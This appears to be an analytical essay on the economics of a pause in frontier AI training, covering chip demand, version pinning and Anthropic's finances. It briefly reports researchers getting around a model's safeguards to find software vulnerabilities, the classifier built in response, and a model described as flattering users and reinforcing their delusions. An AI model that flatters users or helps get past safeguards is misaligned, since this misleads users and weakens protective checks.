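A worldwide pause would stop closer to a fifth of the industry's computing than half, because much of the world's compute does not belong to the leading developers. Half is an upper estimate that assumes everyone who owns AI chips uses them as OpenAI does. It is a better estimate for a supplier that sells mostly to frontier developers.

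Without a pause, the fleet would add 61 units in six months at the same growth rate. If the six-month pause frees a fifth, customers need only 29 new units, and if it frees half, they need none and 19 old units stand idle. But everyone would know the date when training could resume. An AI company that cancelled its orders would be short of chips on that date, while its competitors might not be, so most companies would probably keep buying. They would not have this reason to buy during an open-ended pause, although existing contracts for future capacity would keep some orders in place for a while.

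### Would customers use the freed chips?

The fleet example assumes that customers' use of AI keeps growing 2.6-fold a year when the models stop improving. The table below changes only that growth rate. Sales without a pause are 160 in every row.

| Growth in customers' use | New units if a fifth is freed | New units if half is freed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 20 | 0 (25 idle) |
| 2-fold | 60 | 0 |
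| 2.6-fold | 108 | 30 |
| 3.25-fold | 160 | 63 |

So if a pause frees a fifth of the fleet, chip makers lose nothing as long as customers' use grows 3.25-fold. If it frees half, their use would have to grow 5.2-fold.

Recent growth has been faster than either figure, at least when counted in tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that the number of tokens processed by Google had been growing about tenfold a year, as had an outside estimate for all providers. The capacity to produce tokens with a model of fixed size was growing only 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI calls the comparison highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models that process those tokens are. If those models have been getting smaller, a tenfold rise in tokens needs much less than a tenfold rise in compute.

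Better hardware also reduces the need for new units. Epoch AI estimates that over the year to November 2026, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Some of the tenfold growth happened because models were improving rapidly. Agents that can finish long programming tasks use far more tokens than a chatbot does, and a few years ago no model could run them well. If models stopped improving, growth would have to come from new users and from existing users finding more work for them. There is still room for that, since only about 47% of software developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day, and few probably used it as heavily as engineers at Apple, some of whom may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. I expect growth would continue for a year or so and then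 slow, which would make the second year of a long pause worse for chip makers than the fleet example suggests.

### Can training chips serve customers?

Research machines can mostly switch to serving users. Many need little conversion, since RL already relies on inference software. Forlini describes software Anthropic has built to assign chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD the work that suits each. Companies can also rent out whole data centres. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic its Colossus 1 site, with compute equal to about 300,000 H100s, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

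A converted chip's usefulness depends on its memory. To answer a request, a model first reads the whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token. Epoch AI worked through the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model whose trillion weights occupy 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips needs almost a millisecond just to read them. If the rack serves hundreds of users together, one reading of the weights can produce a token for each user.

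The chips also have to read a record of what each user has written so far, and users can't share these records. The record takes up about a quarter of a gigabyte for a request of 8,000 tokens and grows with the length of the task, so an agent working through a large body of code uses far more memory than someone asking a short question. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and newer GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens per second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000. A freed chip can therefore serve about 40 times as many tokens to people with short questions as to those with the longest tasks.

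This leaves a market for new chips even when old ones are available. OpenAI has designed its own inference chip, and its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* presents the chip as faster and more power-efficient. A company short of electricity might prefer to buy chips like these and switch off its oldest training machines. Chip sales would then be higher than in the fleet example, but the orders might go to different suppliers.

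### Is there a queue for chips now?

If customers already want more compute than they can get, freed chips would go to them first, and chip makers would lose fewer sales. Suppose the fleet has 100 units and customers are waiting for another 20. If a pause frees a fifth of the fleet, those customers take all 20 freed units. Customers then use 100 units, need 260 a year later and buy 160 new ones, as many as without a pause. If the pause frees half of the fleet, customers buy 82 new units, compared with 30 if none had been waiting.

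There is good evidence that buyers are waiting for more compute. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) said that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet full demand. By May, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. According to Sacra, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher cost in the third quarter, and its revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. A page in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November, still describes demand as exceeding supply.

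But the queue includes the AI companies' own researchers. A pause would remove much of their demand, so rental prices could fall even if no customer left. The shortage also seems to come mainly from long agentic work. Epoch AI calculated that the GB200 and GB300 chips alone, about 40% of the total supply, could have handled all the world's tokens with a model like Kimi K2.6 if the requests were short or medium in length. The queue is probably large enough to soften the effect of freeing a fifth of the fleet, but I doubt it could absorb half.

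### Which suppliers are most exposed

Makers of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations, would lose the most money. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest. Nvidia sells to almost everyone, but Amazon's Trainium business depends far more on one frontier developer, Anthropic, which at the end of 2025 was using Trainium chips equal to about 500,000 H100s at a single Amazon campus in Indiana. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, has grown quickly because of similar demand. It shipped about 800,000 of those chips in the third quarter of 2026, with more total computing power than OpenAI's entire fleet had at the end of 2025.

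Memory makers would also lose sales if fewer accelerators were sold, since each one contains a fixed amount of high-bandwidth memory, the fast and expensive kind that sits beside the processor. This memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. But inference for customers needs more memory relative to its arithmetic than training does, so a move towards inference would favour chips with more memory. Memory makers should therefore lose a smaller share of their sales than Nvidia would.

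Networking companies, by contrast, would lose sales both because customers would buy fewer chips and because they would buy less networking equipment for each one. A large training run has to combine results from tens of thousands of chips at every step, which requires fast switches and optical cables between racks. A single rack can serve a model the size of Kimi K2.6, so new data centres built only for inference would need less of this equipment per chip.

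Foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, depend less on any one customer. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips, whoever designs them, so it would lose little business if orders moved from Nvidia to a maker of inference chips. A fall in total orders would hurt it more. TSMC could offer some of the spare capacity to makers of phone and computer processors, but the production lines that join AI processors to their memory have few other uses.

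## Test how much customers need new versions

During a training-only pause, every customer would use a model that had stopped improving. Many businesses already choose to stay on an unchanging model for a while, so their habits give some idea of how much users would miss new versions. The evidence is much better for a pause of months than for one of years.

### How pinned versions work

Software that uses a model has to name the model in each request. OpenAI's dated name "gpt-5-2025-08-07" always refers to the same snapshot, so a customer who uses it has a pinned version, which stays the same when newer ones appear. The plain name "gpt-5" is an alias, which OpenAI can point at a newer snapshot.

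Businesses pin a model version for three main reasons. One is repeatable output. If an insurer uses a model to sort claims into categories, a new version might be more accurate on average but sort borderline claims differently, so this year's figures would no longer be comparable with last year's. A pinned model can still give different answers to the same question, because its word selection is partly random, but its general behaviour stays the same.

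Another reason is that testing a new version takes work. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch. A company with dozens of uses for a model has to do this for each one. The third reason is that a regulator or a bank's own risk committee may have approved a product with a particular version inside it, and changing the version can require a new review.

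For these customers a new version is partly a nuisance, and a pause would give them a rest from it.

### How long providers keep a version

Providers eventually retire old versions, and requests to a retired model fail. Make, whose product links business applications, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automation still using Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 after that date would stop working.

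The table gives lifetimes calculated from OpenAI's shutdown schedule and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Each lifetime starts on the date in the version's name, which can be a few weeks before release.

| Version | Dated | Shutdown | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
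| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 months | 6 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |

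Versions from 2025 have mostly lasted between 12 and 21 months, while some from 2024 lasted more than two years. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and perhaps only two weeks for previews. It may give less notice for safety or legal reasons. OpenAI gave customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice and listed no reason in its schedule.

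Customers who buy a model through a cloud company can face a different retirement date from the one its developer sets. Microsoft's Azure retired standard deployments of GPT-4o on March 31, 2026, according to Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a page that tracks changes to AI services. Automatic upgrades began on March 9, so some customers would have received a different model without doing anything. Azure's date for GPT-4.1 was October 14, three months before OpenAI's. Snowflake, which stores and analyses business data, planned to drop Claude Opus 4 on May 1, about six weeks before Anthropic did. Its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* also lists two of OpenAI's open-weight models for removal that day. Customers could still run those two on their own hardware because the weights are public.

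Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. A pause would largely remove that reason, since providers would release no new flagship models and the chips used for training would be available to run existing ones. Providers could then keep their whole current range running for longer, and customers would face fewer forced upgrades. But a company might still drop an old model that earned little. To guarantee continuity, the rules of a pause would therefore have to specify which models providers must keep and for how long.

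### How quickly customers move to newer models

Most customers who are free to choose move quickly to new models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models, and checked many of their findings against Azure records. The ten most-used models at the time of the study had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. When Anthropic released a new version of Sonnet, its mid-priced model, most of the new version's customers came from older Sonnets. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter, found that use of a new model rises fast and levels off within weeks.

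A minority of customers keep using an older model after newer ones come out. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, grouped users by the month in which they first used a model. About 40% of those who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. People who started later left much sooner. The study suggests that the early users had found the first model that could do a particular job and had built their software around it. But the 40% includes anyone who came back at all, even people who by then sent most of their work to a newer model, so it overstates how many had declined to upgrade.

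*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found a similar pattern among open-weight models: Qwen2.5-72B was still heavily used after its developer had released several successors. The study measured demand at only one point in time, so it can't show how fast users were leaving.

Many customers also do without the strongest model. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) found that about 84% of the tokens used by the leading models on OpenRouter between November 2025 and May 2026 went to models that scored more than 10% below the week's best on an index of general ability. In one week of August, six models handled 80% of the traffic at an average of about $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5.

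These customers may still need new models to be trained, because a weaker model isn't necessarily an old one. Given how fast the popular models change, many of the cheap ones must have been recent, and their users were benefiting from progress through lower prices. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of models that were state of the art in 2023 had fallen roughly a thousandfold. A middle pause would stop some of that decline, because nobody could train a new small model that outperformed the old large ones.

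### What the samples miss

OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they can often change models by editing one line of code, and many of them are looking for a bargain. OpenRouter also doesn't record requests sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or to open-weight models that people run themselves. YipitData, a firm that sells market data, found that OpenRouter's developers shifted towards cheaper models in early 2026, while large companies buying through cloud providers still preferred expensive frontier models.

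Azure's records cover more of those large companies, but they don't show when a company moved to Claude. Azure did not offer Anthropic's models during the period that Demirer and colleagues studied, so such a company would only have appeared to use Azure less. More than half of the firms in the study used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their requests to one model. Keeping the same model is practical for many firms because they have only one to test and maintain.

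Spending records can mislead too. Tunguz cites data from Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, showing that Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of Anthropic tokens and 11% of spending on Anthropic a month after launch. Tunguz takes this as a sign that buyers care about price. They probably do, but Fable 5 had also been unavailable for much of that month.

None of these sources separates customers who upgraded because they wanted to from those who upgraded because their old version was about to be withdrawn. The second group could be large, since versions can last as little as a year.

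### Two services that disappeared

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some felt they had lost a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It removed the model again on February 13, 2026. By then, GPT-4o had only 0.1% of daily traffic, according to ypyl's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026).

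That figure probably understates how many people would have kept GPT-4o if it had remained the default, because users had to pay for it and select it from a menu. But people's attachment to a model doesn't prove that keeping it is good for them. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o flattered users and reinforced their delusions, and that the campaign to save it was itself a symptom.

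Businesses that had pinned a dated version of GPT-4o, however, could keep using it through OpenAI's programming interface (API). OpenAI doesn't plan to shut down those versions until January 2027, 17 months after ChatGPT users first lost the model.

The second case began three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other models were unaffected, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

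On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were over 100 companies and federal agencies. Officials lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline.

The suspension seems to have done little damage to businesses. Forrester, a technology advisory firm, argues in *Total Recall* that most had not yet built anything important on models that were only days old. It warns that a later suspension could be much worse, and advises companies to test a substitute for every model they use. Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it switched its customers' automated tasks from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 and that none of them had downtime. Cosmic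 has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because Opus 4.8 was recent and still available.

For customers who switched to Opus 4.8, the suspension mainly meant going about three weeks without Fable 5's improvements, because they went back to the best Claude model generally available before June 9. They would have been much worse off if they had spent a year building on Fable 5.

In both cases, people had trouble because they lost a model they were using. GPT-4o's users were upset even though a newer model had replaced it, and Fable 5's customers had to switch within hours. Neither group would have faced a sudden loss if OpenAI and Anthropic had left those services running unchanged.

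### What ages in an unchanged model

A model's weights don't deteriorate, but its knowledge becomes outdated and attackers learn more about it.

*Recent events.* A model has no information about events after its training data ends, except what users or software give it. Two years into a pause, a model whose data ended six months before the pause would be two and a half years out of date. Retrieval can fill much of this gap without training. Software searches the web or a company's files and adds the relevant passages to the request before the model answers. This works well for a question such as today's interest rate. It works less well when the model doesn't detect that anything has changed. A model asked to plan a company's taxes might apply a relief that the government abolished last year, without searching for the current rules.

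Retrieval also makes requests longer, so a model that needs more reference material each year becomes more expensive to run.

A model trained before a new version of a programming library will write code for the old version. Tools can usually fix this without changing the model's weights. An agent can run the code, read the error message, look up the current documentation and try again. This takes longer, and it is harder when the documentation is poor or the library is entirely new.

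Providers sometimes change the software around a model rather than the model itself. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's API no longer accepts three settings that control how random a model's answers are. A customer who adopts that version has to remove the settings even when using an old model. OpenAI scheduled Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents, to close on November 30. Staying on the same model version doesn't protect a customer from changes like these, although a provider could avoid them by keeping its old interfaces and tools.

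*Attacks.* Retrieval won't help much against new ways around a model's safeguards, which usually require maintenance training of either the model or the programs that guard it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives an example from the June suspension, when the company trained a new classifier to recognise the method the Amazon researchers had found. The classifier blocked that method in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and those requests went to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

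Such repairs could become a serious burden over a long pause. Attackers would have years to study the same models, and Anthropic expects someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. If each repair blocked a little more legitimate work, customers would gradually get less from the same model. Anthropic plans to refine its classifiers so that they block less legitimate work, but that takes more training.

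Customers' own fine-tuned models also become outdated. A middle pause would allow customers to update them, but that would be of little use if their provider no longer offered fine-tuning. OpenAI is already closing its self-service fine-tuning. New customers lost access in May 2026, and existing ones can't start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep running only until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

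### An old version by choice, or nothing newer for years

A company that pins a version today can switch whenever a newer one is worth the trouble. During a worldwide pause, it would keep its version because nothing better was coming. Its daily experience might be the same at first, but the drawbacks of keeping that version would soon differ.

Suppose each new release is worth an extra $1,000 a month to a firm, a release comes out every three months, and testing and adopting one costs $10,000. Upgrading for a single release would take ten months to pay for itself. If the firm waits a year, it gets the benefit of four releases at once, worth $4,000 a month, and recovers the cost in two and a half months. So it upgrades once a year and uses an outdated model for most of that time, which makes it look as if it doesn't mind missing new releases.

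Suppose a pause begins just after the firm has upgraded. The firm loses nothing in the first year, because it would not have upgraded then anyway. In the second year it misses $48,000 of benefits but saves the $10,000 cost of upgrading, so it loses $38,000. In the third year it is eight releases behind and loses $86,000. Anyone who looked only at the first year would badly underestimate the later losses.

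Pinning is therefore fairly good evidence about the six-month pause. Companies regularly keep a version for a year or more, so six months without a new one would interrupt few of their plans, although some would feel the delay afterwards. Pinning is weaker evidence about a two-year pause, which would last longer than most of the recent versions stay available, and very weak evidence about an open-ended one. Even GPT-4o, which will have lasted 29 months, had better alternatives for most of that time, and the customers who gained most from switching had presumably done so.

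For this reason, the remaining users of an old model are a biased sample. They include people whose task the model already does well, such as sorting emails or translating product descriptions. A better model might be worth almost nothing to them, and many could probably keep using the old one for years with retrieval and safety repairs.

Usage data are least informative about jobs that no model can yet do. *State of AI* describes users who try one model after another on a problem that none has solved, and stay when one works. Until then, they have no suitable version to pin, so they appear in the data as customers who come and go, or don't appear at all. A hospital waiting for a model reliable enough to check prescriptions, for example, might have no AI service to lose in a pause, but it would have to keep waiting.

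## Work out what happens to an AI company's income

Customers could manage for months without a new model. The companies that sell the models have more to lose from a pause, because they have hired staff and reserved data centres expecting sales to keep growing fast. But a pause would also cut their spending on training, which is one of their largest costs, and at first the saving could outweigh the lost sales.

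### Anthropic's accounts

An AI company's operating profit is

revenue − computing for customers − computing for research and training − other costs

Anthropic is the best company to examine because it had to publish its finances before selling shares. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, with results up to June. A week later it added third-quarter results, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail.

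| $ billion, 2026 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Other costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. The half-year total for compute, $8.945 billion, appears in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The third-quarter compute figure is calculated from Sacra's ratio of $1.72 in revenue per dollar of compute.

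Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its first in the six quarters that the prospectus covers, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue at the start of 2025, 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, and about 58 cents in the third.

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on its $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute it reserves years ahead, and on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

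These totals don't separate research from serving customers, so suppose Anthropic splits its compute evenly between the two, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025. Research and training would then have cost about $4.9 billion in the third quarter, more than eight times the operating loss.

### If every company stops

Imagine that a worldwide pause had applied throughout the third quarter and customers had bought exactly as much as they did.

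| $ billion, Q3 2026 | Actual | Pause, compute bill falls | Pause, compute bill stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Compute for customers | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Compute for research | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Other costs | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −0.6 | +4.4 | −0.6 |

(Rounding accounts for small differences in the sums.)

A company that stops training doesn't automatically stop paying for the chips, so the last column is possible. But Anthropic could probably get close to the middle column because $5.0 billion of its compute is short-term. It could move customers onto the chips that researchers no longer needed and let the expensive short-term contracts run out. Those contracts cost about as much as half of the compute bill. The saving would arrive over some months as the contracts expired, and it would be smaller if research takes less than half of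 the computing. A middle pause would also leave some research running, such as safety work and maintenance training, so $4.4 billion is an upper estimate.

Other costs, including salaries, pay in shares, and sales and marketing, would fall much less. A company that expects to resume training in six months won't dismiss researchers it would have to hire back, perhaps from a competitor. Under an open-ended pause, it would have less reason to keep them all.

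Revenue is harder to predict. Without a pause, Anthropic would have kept releasing better models and selling more, so its revenue during a pause should be compared with the sales it would otherwise have made.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out pay in shares and the donation charge, was 15% in that quarter. That implies adjusted costs of $14.4 billion. Subtracting $9.9 billion of compute leaves about $4.5 billion for everything else, or 27% of revenue. Serving customers takes another 29% of revenue on the half-and-half assumption. If both costs rise and fall with sales, each dollar of lost revenue reduces profit by about 44 cents.

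Saving $4.9 billion a quarter on research therefore makes up for about $11 billion of missing quarterly revenue. Suppose sales would have grown 25% a quarter without a pause and grow 10% a quarter with one (both invented rates):

| Quarters into the pause | Revenue without a pause ($bn) | Revenue with a pause ($bn) | Gap ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 | 18.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 26.5 | 20.5 | 6.0 |
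| 3 | 33.1 | 22.6 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 41.4 | 24.8 | 16.6 |

Profit is higher with the pause for the first three quarters and lower from the fourth. A six-month pause would therefore end while Anthropic's profit was still higher than it would have been without one, though the company would then have to catch up on the models it had not trained. Profit would stay higher for longer if research spending would otherwise have kept rising, as it has until now.

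OpenAI would probably save more than Anthropic in proportion to its sales. In the 2025 accounts that Zitron reported, research computing bought from Microsoft was 31% of OpenAI's $34 billion spending. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its annualised revenue was also about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). It was therefore spending about a dollar on compute for each dollar of sales, compared with Anthropic's 58 cents. If half of OpenAI's compute still goes to research, a pause would save it up to $25 billion a year, provided it could get out of its contracts.

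### If one company stops

A company that paused alone would save the same amount but lose more sales, because its customers could buy something better elsewhere. If Anthropic's revenue fell by 20%, to $13.6 billion a quarter, it would still make about $1.0 billion if it no longer had to pay for research computing. If it still had to pay its whole compute bill, it would lose about $4.0 billion. The research saving would cover a 29% fall in revenue, even with no cut in other costs.

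Customers could cut their spending quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's fixed bills with its customers' freedom to leave. Customers could also spend less without leaving, because much of the company's revenue depends on how much they use its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). A bank that sends half of its programming work to a competitor might keep its contract with Anthropic and pay far less.

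The one advantage of stopping alone is that a company can rent out its idle chips, because its competitors would still be training and short of compute. Anthropic's own short-term compute bill shows how much a developer will pay in that position. A worldwide pause would be safest for sales, but every large developer would have spare chips at the same time, so rents would fall. In either case, how much Anthropic could recover depends on whether its contracts let it rent capacity to others.

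Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The law therefore would not force it to train simply because training pays. However, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

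Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, also found that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't do this. In November it added that its models might "imminently" meet its definition of AI that dramatically accelerates progress. A pause would therefore interrupt the plan investors are buying into, whatever happened to that year's profit.

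### How far sales depend on new models

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*. Azhar takes this as a sign that new models drive growth. But much of that 80% reflects how fast the company has grown, so we can't conclude from it that most of the revenue would disappear without new models.

If the figure held in the third quarter, models more than six months old earned less than $3.4 billion. The models on sale in the first quarter had earned $4.7 billion in that quarter, and all of them were at least six months old by the end of September. Their sales therefore fell by more than 25%, which is a real shift to newer models. But even if no customer had switched and only the growth had gone to new models, those models would still have brought in 72% of third-quarter revenue.

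In a worldwide pause, the customers behind that 80% would have no newer model to switch to, so most would presumably stay where they were. The figure is much more worrying for a company that pauses alone, since it shows that a large part of its customers' spending moves to new models within months, and those models would now come from its competitors.

Sales before and after major releases give mixed evidence. The table below combines quarterly and annual figures from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Parekh, Rijo and Tully, 2026).

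| Quarter | Revenue ($bn) | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.4 | – |
| Q2 2025 | 0.8 | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.4 | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.1 | about 50% |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | about 130% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 47% |

The two slowest quarters came right after two of the biggest releases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, so a big release does not always bring an immediate burst of sales. The surge in early 2026 may have been a delayed effect of models released the previous autumn, because businesses take months to test a model and build on it. Parekh credits the surge to two products, Claude Code for programmers and Claude Cowork for office work. Both depend on strong models, but people can keep adopting them after the models stop improving.

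The slow third quarter of 2026 has several possible causes.

Mowshowitz mostly blames the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its competitors'. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Fable had problems with how long it retained customers' data, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use AI less at that time of year, but under two years of fast growth is too little data to measure a seasonal effect reliably.

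Lower prices explain a small part. Contractual discounts and the price cuts that came with new model versions reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been 52% instead of 47%. The government's suspension of Fable 5 can't have done much direct damage, because it ended on July 1, though it may have made some businesses slower to adopt the model.

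Percentage growth also gets harder to sustain as a company gets bigger. Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, a much milder slowdown than the drop in its quarterly growth rate from 144% to 47% suggests. The company had already warned investors that growth would slow, possibly significantly, as sales grew and the market matured.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic suffered because its competitors improved more than it did. A worldwide pause would stop that from happening again, while a pause by Anthropic alone would make it much worse. If the market is maturing, sales will slow whether or not anyone trains, and people would blame a pause for some losses it didn't cause. OpenAI's flat revenue this autumn fits a maturing market somewhat better, since it came after Astra had won over many users.

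Anthropic's net revenue retention was roughly 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. Much of the company's growth therefore came from existing business customers finding more uses for the models. Some of that growth would continue during a pause, but how much is uncertain because the models improved throughout the year in which those customers increased their spending.

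Prices could rise or fall. Anthropic made some of its recent price cuts when it released new versions, and a pause would remove those occasions. A company with the best model would also keep its lead during the pause, so it would have less need to discount. But companies with about equally good models would all have spare chips, and the easiest way to put them to use is to charge less. Prices would probably fall for routine work, which several models already do well.

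### When the compute contracts become unaffordable

The saving on research depends on a company being able to stop paying for chips it doesn't need. But Anthropic has committed to payments over about two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. These commitments totaled roughly $800 billion in its October prospectus and $895.4 billion in the November amendment.

Some of these contracts can be cancelled. But Tully examined seven of them, worth $630 billion in total, and found that $441 billion (70%) is non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. Either company may cancel Anthropic's agreement to rent data centres from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In some newer deals Anthropic buys the chips itself and puts them in buildings that others operate, which should be cheaper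 in the long run but leaves it owning chips that it can't return.

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's sales come to $68 billion a year. Costs other than compute take 27% of that, leaving about $50 billion a year to pay for compute.

Anthropic also has large reserves. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its initial public offering then raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders were selling about 3% of the shares, judging by Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the company had roughly $225 billion to draw on.

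The table shows what happens if the $895 billion falls due in equal yearly amounts over different periods. The last column gives the minimum yearly revenue growth Anthropic would need to meet its commitments without running out of money. This assumes the contracts supply all the compute the company needs and that it raises no more money.

| Payments spread over | Yearly bill ($bn) | Yearly revenue that covers the bill ($bn) | Lowest affordable growth, using reserves |
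|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 45 | 61 | −4% a year |
| 10 years | 90 | 123 | 5% a year |
| 7 years | 128 | 175 | 17% a year |
| 5 years | 179 | 245 | 42% a year |

In the 10-year case, for example, if sales stayed flat, Anthropic would fall $40 billion short each year and its reserves would last between five and six years. If sales grew 5% a year, the reserves would last ten years.

The timing of the payments therefore matters more than the total. Today's revenue would cover the payments with a little to spare if they were spread over 20 years, but it would have to more than triple to cover them over five.

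The known contracts suggest that the bill will be largest in the next few years. Parekh lists $161 billion of five-year leases for Google's chips, supplied through Broadcom, or about $32 billion a year. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* dates that arrangement from 2027 to 2031 and puts Amazon's at more than $100 billion over ten years. With $15 billion a year for SpaceX, the three come to about $57 billion in 2028. Spreading the remaining $595 billion or so over 10 to 20 years would add $30 billion to $60 billion a year, for a 2028 total of $87 billion to $117 billion. That would put the next few years between the 10-year and 7-year rows.

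On those assumptions, Anthropic's danger point is revenue growth of between 5% and 17% a year. That is very low for a company whose sales grew 47% in one quarter, but falling prices could slow its growth to that level. If customers used 50% more AI each year and paid 30% less for each unit, revenue would grow by only 5%.

Cancelling contracts would help a good deal. If Anthropic could drop, without penalty, the cancellable 30% of the contracts Tully examined, it would owe about $706 billion, and in the 10-year case it could pay that without any growth.

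A six-month worldwide pause is therefore very unlikely to make Anthropic's commitments unaffordable. Even a two-year pause with flat sales would leave some of its reserves unspent, using up $80 billion if payments fall due over 10 years and $156 billion if they fall due over seven. The US-only pause would be riskier, because foreign competitors could keep improving and Anthropic's sales might fall. An open-ended pause with flat sales could exhaust the reserves in about three years if payments fall due over seven years.

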